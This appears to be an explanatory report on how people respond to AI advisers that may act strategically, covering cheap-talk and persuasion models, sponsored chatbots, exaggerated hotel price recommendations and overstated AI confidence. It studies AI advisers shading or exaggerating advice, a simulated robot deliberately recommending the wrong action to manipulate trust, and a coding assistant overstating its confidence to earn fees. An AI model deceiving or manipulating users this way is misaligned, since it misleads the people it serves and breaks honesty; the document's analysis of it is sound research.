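# How people respond to AI advisers that may be acting strategically

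## The advice game between a person and an AI system

People ask AI systems which product to buy, whether a symptom matters or whether to accept a job offer. In these exchanges, the AI system is the adviser, which supplies a prediction, a recommendation or a statement of confidence, and the person is the user, who makes the decision. An adviser is strategic when its output depends on how that output will affect the user's decision, whether or not the effect serves the user. Economists have modelled strategic advice between humans since the early 1980s, and their models can be applied to AI systems with some care.

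For example, a person might ask the shopping assistant on an electronics retailer's website which laptop to buy, with prices ranging from $500 to $1,500. After a few questions, the assistant can estimate much better than the person which laptop would suit them. The person's payoff depends on how closely the laptop matches their needs. The retailer's payoff also depends on this, because customers return badly matched laptops. But the retailer earns a commission that rises with the price, so it does best when the person buys a somewhat more expensive laptop than the one that suits them best.

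A game theorist would treat the assistant as a player with its own payoff. This is shorthand, because the payoff belongs to whoever wrote the software's instructions or set its training objective. The assistant counts as strategic if its outputs track that payoff.

The game also depends on what each side believes. The user has a rough idea of what they need and perhaps suspects a commission. The retailer can learn from its sales records how shoppers respond to recommendations. If shoppers are sceptical of every expensive suggestion, an assistant that the retailer has tuned on those records will recommend differently, which gives shoppers a reason to change how sceptical they are. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies at which this process stops, because neither side gains by changing its own strategy given the other's. Real users may never reach one, so this report uses equilibrium as a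 benchmark for behaviour, not a forecast.

### Where the adviser's interest comes from

Commission is the clearest source of an adviser's interest in what it recommends, and advertising is closely related. OpenAI began testing advertisements in its chatbot ChatGPT in February 2026, starting with logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertising revenue had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them to date. It also reported that over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare options and make decisions.

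OpenAI states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI chooses them by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to ads. According to an OpenAI help page, users can turn off personalisation, but ads will still be matched to the current chat. If OpenAI follows this policy, its commercial interest affects which ads users see but does not affect the advice. However, the assurance comes from OpenAI itself, and users cannot check it from inside a conversation.

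It may also become harder to tell ad slots from answers. Geo.tv's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers in September. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company on exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. OpenAI has also expanded the tools advertisers use to measure the effect of their ads (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). This matters for the advice game because an operator who can observe what people do after a message can learn which messages work.

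An AI adviser can have an interest in what the user decides even when no seller is involved. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a system for recommending what the user already favours, even if the decision turns out badly.

Even an adviser who wants the same thing as the user can give strategic advice, in order to correct the user's mistakes. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) studies this case in the laboratory. In the game, the receiver currently takes action 1, but the best action may be 1, 2 or 3. The message comes either from a sender who knows the best action and shares the receiver's goal, or from a computer that always recommends 3, and the receiver cannot tell which. With Ballyk's payoffs, a wary receiver should accept a recommendation of 2 but refuse 3. A helpful sender who knows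 that 3 is best therefore does better by recommending 2, since this at least moves the receiver closer to 3.

Most receivers were wary, as the theory requires, but the senders adapted badly. In the first round, 63% of senders told the truth, as if receivers would accept anything, and 21% used the optimal shading. After twenty rounds with feedback, still only 45% used it. That share rose to 78% when Ballyk let senders state what they would recommend against each possible receiver strategy, so most senders could work out the right answer once they knew how the receiver would react. An AI system optimised on users' actual reactions gets that information in training. It could plausibly learn the shading that most of these senders missed, and its users would then receive inaccurate advice from a system whose interests don't conflict with theirs.

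### Cheap talk

Telling this shopper that a laptop is right for them does not itself affect the assistant's payoff, and the shopper cannot verify the claim before buying. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), and its simplest version needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the laptop case, it is the price that would suit the user best, where 0 stands for $500 and 1 for $1,500. The adviser observes the state and sends a message, and the user then picks a number. The user's loss is the squared distance between the choice and the state. The adviser's loss is the squared distance between the choice and a target, which equals the state plus a bias *b*. With *b* = 0.1, the operator's best outcome is always a laptop $100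 more expensive than the user's.

If the user believes every report, an adviser that observes 0.5 reports 0.6 and gets exactly the choice it prefers. A user who understands this subtracts 0.1 from each report. The adviser's best response is then to add 0.2, the user responds by subtracting 0.2, and the exaggeration grows until the reports cluster at the top of the scale and no longer distinguish one state from another. Precise and truthful reporting is never an equilibrium in this model, however small the bias.

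Vague reporting can be. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives the rule for the boundaries in this version of the model:

next cutoff = 2 × current cutoff − previous cutoff + 4*b*

The rule holds because an adviser that observes a state exactly on a cutoff must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Otherwise it would switch to one of them and the cutoff would move. With two intervals and a bias of 0.1, the previous cutoff is 0 and the next is 1, so 1 = 2 × cutoff + 0.4 and the cutoff is 0.3. The assistant in effect says either "a cheap one" (below $800) or "a better one" (above $800). A user who hears the first message knows only that the state lies between 0 and 0.3 and chooses the middle, 0.15.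 After the second message, the user chooses 0.65. At the cutoff, the adviser prefers 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so it has no reason to misreport.

The bias makes the intervals unequal. "A cheap one" goes against the operator's interest, so the user can take it as fairly precise, while "a better one" has to cover more than two thirds of the range. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Even if the first interval had almost no length, three intervals would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1, so at most two messages can carry information.

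The user's expected loss is the variance that remains after the message, 0.031. Without advice, the user would choose 0.5 every time and expect a loss of 0.083. In dollars, advice reduces the typical miss (the square root of the expected loss) from about $290 to about $175. The adviser's expected loss always equals the user's plus *b*², so the adviser also does better when the message conveys some information. The same calculation for other levels of bias gives the following.

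| Bias | Most messages that can carry information | Cutoffs | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | none | none | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by the whole length of the scale, so the first has no length and the advice conveys nothing. The losses in the table are for the most informative equilibrium at each level of bias. Every level also has what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages are unrelated to the state and the user is right to ignore them. The model covers a single encounter, so it leaves out reputation.

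### A rule fixed in advance

The cheap-talk adviser picks its message after seeing the state. The game changes if the operator can fix a rule beforehand and show it to users. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this setting, using the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The numbers in that example apply directly to a shop.

Suppose the assistant sells a drawing tablet that suits 30% of shoppers. Shoppers know this figure but not whether the tablet suits them, and they buy if they think the chance of a good fit is at least 50%. The operator earns a commission on every sale. Without advice, nobody buys, but if the assistant tells each shopper the truth, 30% buy.

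The operator can do better than the truth. Take 100 shoppers, 30 of whom would be happy with the tablet. The best rule for the operator is to recommend the tablet to all 30 and also to 30 of the other 70, chosen at random. The assistant now recommends it to 60 shoppers, half of whom it suits. A shopper who receives a recommendation and knows the rule therefore puts the chance of a good fit at exactly 50%, and buys. Sales reach 60%, although every shopper understands that the operator designed the rule to sell as many tablets as possible. (At exactly 50% the shopper is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that ties go the sender's way. Recommending to slightly fewer of the 70 would remove the need for that assumption.)

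Shoppers gain nothing from this advice. Without it, nobody buys, which is the right decision for 70 shoppers out of 100. Under the operator's rule, 30 shoppers rightly buy and 40 rightly don't, so the total is still 70. The recommendation contains real information, but the operator has set the rule so that all the benefit goes to the seller.

This result depends on the operator committing to a recommendation rule in advance. The operator wants the sale even when the assistant finds that the tablet does not suit a shopper. If the assistant could choose its message after learning this, it would recommend the tablet to everyone, so shoppers would learn nothing and sales would fall back to zero. Wolitzky lists this situation, in which the sender wants the same action whatever the state, among those where cheap talk cannot convey any information. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that the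 receiver sees the rule and that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result.

Whether an AI adviser meets the commitment assumption is debatable. Software seems well suited to commitment because a program applies the same rule to millions of people, which a human salesperson cannot credibly promise to do. But users rarely see the rule, and the operator can change it overnight. Wolitzky makes the broader point that the commitment assumption is often inappropriate. For a chatbot with unpublished instructions, cheap talk seems the safer starting model. Persuasion becomes the better model the more outsiders can inspect the system or observe a long record of its recommendations.

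Bringing the two players' interests closer together allows more communication in Crawford and Sobel's model but can reduce it in Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

### Naive and sophisticated users

Both calculations assume a sophisticated user, one who knows how the adviser chooses its messages and responds optimally. A naive user takes the advice at face value and, in the tablet example, does worse. When shoppers are naive, the operator doesn't need to limit its recommendations, so the assistant recommends the tablet to everyone. Everyone buys it, and 70 in 100 purchases are mistakes.

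In the laptop example, by contrast, the naive user does better than the sophisticated one. The adviser reports the state plus 0.1 (or 1, near the top of the scale), and the naive user follows the report. This user always overspends a little, but the expected loss is about 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the sophisticated user in equilibrium. Suspicion protects the sophisticated user from paying $100 too much, but it also means the adviser can convey only two crude categories instead of its detailed knowledge. By the same calculation, a naive user does better than one who ignores the adviser until the bias reaches about 0.33.

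Users still have reason to be suspicious. A single sophisticated user among many naive ones does best, because the assistant's exaggeration is then fixed at 0.1 and this user can subtract it to recover the state almost exactly. Problems arise when many users subtract and the operator adjusts in response. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises two theoretical results on such mixed populations. If some receivers are credulous and the scale has no upper limit, full revelation is possible again, because exaggeration can grow without the reports bunching at the top. If a small proportion of senders are honest and a small proportion of receivers are naive, only one equilibrium survives (given a further technical condition), and it is close to the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model.

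How much scepticism helps depends on how the adviser's interests differ from the user's. It helps most against an adviser that gains from a sale whether or not the product suits the user. If the adviser has only a slight bias in a known direction, general distrust can harm the user more than the bias would.

### How far people discount a biased expert

Shops usually carry more than one product, which can make cheap talk credible in a way it wasn't in the tablet example. Wolitzky's notes give the example of a seller with two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer's alternative to buying is worth a random amount on the same scale. If the seller says nothing, the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says only which good is better, the chance of a sale rises to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. The statement is credible because calling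 one good better also means calling the other worse.

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested an advice game on 80 students at Indiana University in 2011. Half played consultants and half played clients. One of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and the other was worth nothing, and only the consultant knew which. The client also had a private alternative worth between $0 and $10. The consultant recommended A or B, and the client then chose A, B or the alternative. The consultant earned nothing if the client chose the alternative. In the baseline version, the consultant received $8 if the client chose either project. In the biased version, the consultant received $10 for A and $5 for B, and both players knew this.

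Consultants' financial incentives influenced their advice. They falsely recommended A 41% of the time when B was the better project, and falsely recommended B 13% of the time when A was better. Clients responded by accepting recommendations of A less often than recommendations of B (45% versus 77%).

Clients discounted recommendations of A too heavily. In the experiment, experts recommended A in 87 of every 100 cases in which A was better and in 41 of every 100 in which B was better, so a recommendation of A was right in 87 cases out of 128, or 68%. Because the value of the alternative was uniformly distributed, a client who weighed this correctly and did not mind risk would have accepted 68% of the time instead of 45%. Part of the shortfall may be ordinary caution, since clients in the unbiased baseline accepted 79% of the time, when the same calculation gives an optimal rate of about 89%.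 But the gap for the favoured product was more than twice as large. Chung and Harbaugh infer that clients underestimated how much a biased expert can still communicate.

Despite this mistake, clients' rough discounting of the advice earned them about three quarters of what they could have gained from it. They earned $27.42 on average across all four versions of the game, compared with the $20 they would have earned by always taking the alternative and the $30.06 they would have earned by responding optimally. If consultants had always been honest and clients had trusted them accordingly, clients would have earned $37.50, and consultants would have earned $29.25 instead of $22.02.

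These results may not apply when the consultant is a machine. If consultants cared only about their payments, they would all recommend A whenever B was better, and a recommendation of A would give the client no information. In the experiment, such recommendations kept some value because many people dislike lying. Of the 40 consultants, 8 lied in fewer than a fifth of the cases where lying paid, and only 7 lied in at least four fifths of them. An AI adviser's reluctance to lie depends on its training and instructions. A level of suspicion that seems too high for a human consultant might be about right for a sponsored chatbot, but only experiments with such chatbots can settle that. Findings on human advisers also differ. Chung and Harbaugh contrast their result with a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in which people discounted experts with known biases too little.

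Another version of the game is relevant to advisers that profit from approval. The consultant earned the same for either project, but both sides knew that B was worth only $5 to the client even when it was the better project. Consultants falsely recommended A, the project the client already leaned towards, 62% of the time, and falsely recommended B 3% of the time. Chung and Harbaugh call this pandering. Equal pay did not prevent it, because the consultant still needed the client to accept one of the projects. A chatbot trained on user ratings has a similar incentive, though the parallel is loose.

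In the remaining version, the client did not know whether the consultant was biased towards A or earned the same for both, much as a shopper may not know whether an assistant has a sponsor. Biased consultants falsely recommended A 56% of the time. Unbiased consultants falsely recommended B 51% of the time, since recommending A would have made them look biased. Clients were wary of recommendations of A, but they accepted recommendations of B 72% of the time when 66% would have been optimal, and they grew more trusting of B as the rounds went on. The experiment had only four sessions of 20 people, too few to show that a gap of this size is more than chance, and Chung and Harbaugh leave open whether people in general overlook how hidden incentives distort the advice of honest experts.

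## Advisers that exaggerate to get a response

In Ballyk's work, helpful senders did best by asking wary receivers for a smaller change than the senders thought right. But even a well-meaning adviser has a reason to ask for more than it thinks right when users apply only part of a recommendation or ignore it until it looks urgent.

### When exaggeration only changes the units

Suppose the price of a hotel room should change by *x* percent. The adviser multiplies this by a factor *k* and recommends a change of *kx*. The hotel manager applies only a share *w* of the recommendation, so the price changes by *wkx*. This share is called the pass-through. If the price should rise by 10% and the manager applies half of any recommendation, an honest recommendation of 10% raises the price by only 5%, so the adviser has to recommend 20% to get the right price.

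Now suppose the manager discovers that *k* is 2. Applying half of each recommendation is already the correct policy. Any user who knows *k* can set *w* = 1/*k* and recover *x* exactly. Exaggeration then only changes the units, like giving a distance in miles instead of kilometres to someone who can convert it.

Users are harmed when *wk* differs from 1. If losses grow with the square of the error, as in the laptop example, a user who takes the advice loses (*wk* − 1)² times as much as one who ignores it. Someone who copies the recommendation has a *w* of 1. At a *k* of 1.2, copying leaves 4% of the loss from ignoring the adviser. At 1.5 it leaves 25%, and at 2 the copier does no better than someone who ignores the adviser. Even rough knowledge of *k* helps a lot. If *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and the user must pick one *w* for both cases, the best choice is 0.6, which leaves 10% of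 the loss on average.

If users cannot observe *k*, a conflict of interest can do harm even when nobody copies. Suppose the best price change for the adviser is 1.2 times the best change for the user. Then *wk* = 1.2 is best for the adviser and *wk* = 1 is best for the user, so *k* keeps rising and *w* keeps falling, as in the cheap-talk model.

Users who copy the advice limit how far the adviser exaggerates. Suppose half of all users copy, the other half divide by the *k* they correctly expect, and the adviser cannot tell them apart. Raising *k* too far makes the copiers change by more than the adviser wants. If the adviser's loss is the squared distance between each user's change and 1.2*x*, *k* settles at about 1.35. If only one user in ten copies, it settles at about 2.07, and the copiers would do better to ignore the advice. Without the conflict of interest, *k* would settle at 1 in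 both cases.

So in this model, exaggeration does damage only if users copy the number, users misjudge *k*, or the adviser's interests differ from theirs. The best field evidence comes from a setting with both copying and an unusual conflict of interest.

### Price recommendations in nine hotels

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that buy pricing advice from a European revenue-management company. The study appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026. The hotels are family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and eight of the nine are in resorts. The data cover about 14 months, with almost 6 million daily observations, each giving the recommended and actual prices of one type of room for one arrival date.

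The company's algorithm uses bookings, weather, local events, public holidays and competitors' prices. A manager who logs in sees the current price next to the recommended one. Accepting recommendations takes one click, while setting a different price means opening another screen and typing it in.

The company and the hotels both want the hotels to price well. The hotels pay a fixed fee, and the company advertises its existing customers' revenue gains to attract new ones. But changing a price takes a manager's time and no effort from the company, whose algorithm does the work automatically. Pricing is a small part of a manager's week, and one manager made 47% of their price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. The company would like managers to change prices more often than they find worthwhile, and overstating the recommended change makes acting on it look more worthwhile.

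Garcia and colleagues model this as follows. The best price change is the sum of three parts, *x*, *y* and *z*. The algorithm observes *x* and recommends *kx*. The manager sees the recommendation, knows how much effort attention takes that day, and decides whether to look into the price. Leaving it alone takes no effort. A manager who makes the effort to look learns *y*, which reflects facts that come to mind quickly, such as the hotel's chef being on leave. The manager can then copy the recommendation, or make a further effort to learn *z* and set any price.

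In equilibrium, managers have correct beliefs about *k*, so the exaggeration does not mislead them. The company still cannot gain by dropping it, because managers who expect a *k* of 1.2 would read an honest 10% recommendation as a true change of about 8% and be less inclined to act. Exaggerating more would not help either, because managers often copy the recommendation, and each copied one would then put the price further off. The equilibrium value of *k* balances more frequent price changes against larger errors when managers copy.

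### What the managers did

Managers changed the price for a given room and date about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week. The chance that a manager changed the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had stayed the same since the last price change, and above 11% if it had changed by more than 10%.

When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases, rising to 95% when the recommended change was above 10%. This is surprising because most models of advice predict that extreme recommendations carry less weight. In Garcia and colleagues' model, this happens because managers attend to small recommended changes only on quiet days, when they also have time to think about the right price. They attend to large ones on busy days too, when they only have time to accept the recommendation.

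Managers made the remaining price changes manually. For these, a recommended change of 1% was associated with an actual change of about 0.72% in the same direction. The managers behaved as if the recommendations were exaggerated.

These figures come from cases in which the room's price initially equaled the recommended price. Such cases make up 34% of the observations and 58% of the price changes. In the full data, managers copied 67% of the time and the manual pass-through was lower, at 0.54. Garcia and colleagues attribute the lower pass-through to measurement error, since the full data include rooms where the manager and the algorithm already disagreed.

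### Why the pass-through overstates the exaggeration

If managers applied 0.72 of each recommendation because they divided it by *k*, then *k* would be 1/0.72, or about 1.39. Garcia and colleagues call this the naive estimate. Their own estimate, 1.2, is lower because managers choose which prices to set by hand.

Suppose the algorithm's information points to a 10% rise and *k* is 1.2, so it recommends 12%. The manager's own information is equally likely to lower the best change by 4 points, leave it alone or raise it by 4 points, so the best change is 6%, 10% or 14%. A manager who copies any recommendation within 3 points of the best change will type in a price only when the best change is 6%. An observer who looked only at manual changes would see a 6% change where the algorithm recommended 12% and conclude that *k* is 2.

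If the advice were honest, the distortion would disappear. The algorithm would recommend 10%, the manager would set the price by hand at 6% or 14%, and manual changes would average 10%. So in this model, a pass-through below 1 is evidence of some exaggeration but overstates its size.

To correct for this, Garcia and colleagues chose their model's parameters so that simulated managers matched seven features of the data, including how often managers changed prices and how often they copied. They also required that the company could not gain by secretly changing *k*. The estimate for all hotels together is 1.2. Their introduction gives a range of 1.05 to 1.5 across individual hotels, but their hotel-by-hotel estimates imply a wider range, from about 1.08 to 1.67.

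### How sure the exaggeration is

The evidence that the algorithm exaggerates is indirect, because Garcia and colleagues did not have access to its code and inferred *k* from how managers responded. They point out that a fairly crude algorithm could produce the same pattern without any strategy. If a noisy signal suggests raising a price by 12%, a careful forecaster would allow for the noise and recommend a smaller rise, perhaps 10%. An algorithm that passed on the raw 12% would look like one that exaggerates. They consider this unlikely, because unadjusted signals are costly when managers copy the recommendations so often. When they estimated *k* without requiring it to be the company's best choice, largely the same hotels had high estimates.

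Their checks do rule out some other motives. A company that cared about revenue rather than profit would recommend prices that are too low, and one that helped hotels collude would recommend prices that are too high. The recommendations showed neither tendency, and managers responded similarly to recommended increases and decreases.

A harder problem is that the model assumes managers are right about *k*. Clients in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment trusted biased experts less than they should have. If hotel managers similarly distrust accurate recommendations, the pass-through would be low even with a *k* of 1. To test this directly, researchers need a setting where the best decision becomes known afterwards, so they can compare it with the advice. Garcia and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

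### What delegation would change

Garcia and colleagues used the estimated model to compare current practice with delegation, in which the algorithm sets the prices itself. They report that, compared with never changing prices, current practice reduces the expected loss from mispricing by 1% to 2%, while delegation would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. Their detailed results give a slightly lower range for current practice, 0.2% to 1.6%, once managers' effort counts as a cost. These are percentages of the mispricing loss, not of revenue, and the study does not convert them into money.

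Delegation does better even though the managers could know more. Information that only the manager can obtain accounts for between 64% and 96% of the variation in the best price, by the model's estimates, but obtaining it takes so much effort that managers seldom do. Without recommendations to copy, they would do almost no better than if they never changed a price.

About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from more frequent price changes. Another 10% comes from ending exaggeration, since an algorithm that sets the price doesn't need to persuade anyone, and the last 10% comes from processing information without effort. Exaggeration is thus a fairly small part of the problem in these hotels. This may be because, in the small model, a copied recommendation still achieves 96% of what an unexaggerated one would at a *k* of 1.2. At 1.67, the highest estimate for any hotel, this falls to about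 56%.

The split depends on several assumptions. The model attributes managers' reluctance to change prices to the attention required. If they had good reasons to keep prices stable, more frequent changes would be worth less. The model also holds competitors' behaviour fixed and assumes that the company would set honest prices once it had control. The company's recommendations showed no upward or downward bias, but its customers could refuse them, and delegation would remove that check.

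In one version of the model, Garcia and colleagues made the effort that attention requires much more variable, so managers had more days on which setting a price was easy. Current practice then did better than delegation, as long as managers held enough of the information.

Some pricing companies offer a compromise, in which the algorithm makes changes within an agreed range and a human must approve anything larger. In the hotel data, however, managers who acted on a recommended change of more than 10% copied it 95% of the time, so human approval might add least for the large changes that require it.

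### Advice designed for users who under-react

The hotel company's exaggeration is inferred, but other researchers have deliberately designed advisers around users' under-reaction to advice. Users often under-react. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, then saw an AI system's assessment and could change their answer. They kept their original answer in 79% of rounds. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, while the AI system was right on 76% of the images. Keeping the original answer was sometimes reasonable, since the AI often agreed with it, but participants would have been more accurate if they had used the advice better.

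Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to get more from such users by overstating the adviser's confidence. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move the slider. They were told the advice came from an AI system, but it was the average answer of earlier participants. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and its stated confidence was roughly calibrated, so answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

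In the first stage, participants changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would move the slider and how far. They then used it to find how to distort the adviser's confidence so that people would give the best final answers. The distortion never changed which answer the adviser favoured. It made the adviser sound surer throughout and removed the weakest statements of confidence, because the model predicted that people would disregard them.

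New participants then received either the original or the distorted advice, with 50 people on each of four tasks. The distorted advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The same distortion, which had been fitted to Americans, raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points among British participants on two tasks. Gains were larger where the adviser was right about 90% of the time than where it was right 78% of the time, which makes sense because overstated confidence also makes wrong answers more persuasive. The samples were small, and participants never learned whether they or the adviser had been right. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users and say it is not ready for practical use.

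An adviser that asks for more can get a worse result when a decision has several steps. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies a user who follows the adviser with a fixed probability and otherwise follows an existing routine. The paper's example can be read as a doctor choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. The new treatment is slightly better if the doctor also follows the adviser's plan for the next step, but it fails if the doctor takes the usual next step instead.

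In one version of the example, the old routine is worth 0.50 and the new plan, followed throughout, is worth 0.55. If the doctor follows each recommendation 90% of the time, the new plan is worth only 0.455, and at 50% it is worth 0.275. Its value falls because the doctor often starts the new treatment and then sometimes reverts to a habit that doesn't fit it. If 90% compliance is expected, the adviser should therefore recommend the old routine, even though the new plan would be better if followed throughout. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any compliance rate between 0 and 100%, and any margin, there is a decision problem in which recommending the ideal plan does worse than giving no advice by at least that margin.

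The right correction for under-reaction depends on the decision. If the user scales down a single number, recommending a larger one can help. If the user follows only some of the steps in a plan, the adviser may need to recommend a plan that still works with steps missing, which is often more modest.

Such adjustments can work in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues at the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use. The researchers changed the algorithm's recommendation for orders where they expected workers to overrule it more than half the time. Workers' deviations fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

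### Recommending the opposite

An adviser that predicts its users' reactions could go beyond exaggerating and recommend the opposite of what it wants them to do. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a simulation, without human participants, in which a robot scouts 15 sites ahead of a human partner and recommends whether to wear heavy protective gear. The gear wastes time if there is no threat, but going without it leads to injury if there is one.

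The partner follows the robot with a probability equal to their current trust in it. That trust rises when a recommendation proves right and falls about twice as much when one proves wrong. When people don't follow the robot, they might use their own judgement or do the opposite of what it recommends. Guo and colleagues compared these two assumptions.

If the robot's planning software assumes that people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends, its best policy once trust falls below 50% is to recommend the wrong action. Near 50%, the robot also gives bad advice on purpose to lower trust further. At 50% trust, its partner is equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite, so the robot has no influence. Very low trust is as useful as very high trust because both make the partner predictable, and it is quicker to reach because failures change trust faster than successes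 do. The robot doesn't give bad advice on purpose if its software assumes that people who distrust it use their own judgement.

The strategy is risky because the robot may be wrong about people. The table gives average mission scores for an accurate robot that starts with 33% trust. Scores closer to zero are better. In the last column, the robot also earns a bonus for gaining trust, and this bonus shrinks as the mission goes on.

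| What the robot assumes distrustful people do | What they actually do | Score without trust bonus | Score with trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| The opposite | Use own judgement | −809 | −763 |
| Use own judgement | The opposite | −878 | −877 |
| Use own judgement | Use own judgement | −711 | −713 |

When people use their own judgement, a robot that wrongly expects them to do the opposite scores −809 instead of −711 and ends the mission with trust at 22% instead of 48%. The trust bonus recovers about half of the lost score, but it makes the robot do worse when people do the opposite. For most advice, it seems safer to assume that people will use their own judgement than that they will systematically do the opposite, so an adviser built on reverse psychology would often perform worse and lose trust.

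### What happens once users find out

Discovery matters most for reverse psychology, which works only while the partner misreads the robot's intentions. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a later robot policy for a card game in which successful reverse psychology can expose the robot's strategy if another player is cheating. A policy based only on the team's winnings used reverse psychology 3,484 times when the other player was cheating. The new policy, which also accounted for lost trust, used it 192 times in that situation and 1,468 times when the other player was not cheating. It learned to avoid using reverse psychology when it was likely to be exposed, which protects trust but does not make the advice more honest.

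Users may take a long time to notice exaggerated confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the participants who worked with an overconfident AI system recognised it as overconfident. Participants using the overconfident system adopted its suggestions 70% of the time, compared with 57% for those using a well-calibrated one, and misused its advice more often.

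If users did work out the distortion in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, they could recover the original calibrated numbers, because higher original confidence always produced higher stated confidence. The accuracy gain could then disappear, because users had under-reacted to those numbers. A designer could respond by distorting the advice more strongly, which would start the spiral from the small model even though both sides want accurate answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how users adapt over time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's main model also leaves this out, since it treats the rate of compliance as fixed whatever the adviser recommends.

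Even without such adaptation, designers can misjudge how users will weigh the advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants received recommendations designed to cancel another AI's error. Averaging the two recommendations would have given a perfect forecast, but participants' average error fell only from 30.3 to 24.9.

In the hotel model, managers already know about the exaggeration and could use *k* to correct for it. But correcting usually takes more effort than it is worth, so they click to accept a price they know is somewhat wrong. Telling them about the exaggeration would not change what they do. A second button that applied the corrected price would help them more, but the company would have to supply the correction, and it would still want managers to act more often than they do.

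## Confidence reports when the AI is paid for being used

The hotel pricing company collected the same fixed fee whether or not managers took its advice on a given day. The operator of an AI system that charges for each task has a more direct interest in what the user decides. Suppose a software engineer asks a coding assistant how likely it is to build a new feature correctly. If the assistant reports high confidence, the engineer pays it to do the work, but if it reports low confidence, the engineer writes the code and the assistant's operator earns nothing.

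Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this exchange and then put a language model in the assistant's place. They argue that an assistant can have such an interest without anyone deliberately designing it, because training on human feedback can also produce manipulative behaviour. An earlier economics paper, Deb, Pai and Mitchell's *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting*, describes a similar expert who, competent or not, wants the client to keep using them for as long as possible. In the Confidence Game, the user is unsure both whether the assistant is honest and whether it is able.

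### How a round works

Each round begins with a task the user wants done. The adviser privately learns its chance of success, which is high if the task is easy for it and low if it is hard. It then reports either high or low confidence. Its private estimate is accurate by assumption, so any false report comes from its incentives and not from poor calibration.

The user can do the work themselves, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the adviser to do it. The adviser keeps the fee even if it fails. The user finds out whether the adviser would succeed only by delegating the work.

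An honest adviser always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Whether honest or strategic, an able adviser finds more tasks easy than a less able one. The user doesn't know how honest or able the adviser is, and updates their beliefs about both after each report and each outcome they see. These beliefs form the adviser's reputation in the next round. Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds.

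Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, the effort of doing it themselves takes away 5 of that value, and the fee for delegating it is 2. Users who do the task themselves are left with 5. Delegating a task that succeeds with probability *p* leaves them with 10*p* − 2 on average, so they should delegate when *p* is above 0.7. The adviser succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If it reported its confidence honestly, users would delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones themselves.

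Now suppose 60% of tasks are easy and strategic advisers always report high confidence. If 70% of advisers are honest, 100 tasks produce 72 high reports, 60 on easy tasks and 12 from strategic advisers with hard tasks. The chance of success after a high report is then 0.80, so the user delegates. If only 10% of advisers are honest, there are 96 high reports, 36 of them from strategic advisers with hard tasks, and the chance of success is 0.675. The user then does every task without help, and even an honest adviser with an easy task gets no work. The user switches between delegating and working alone when 25% of advisers are honest.

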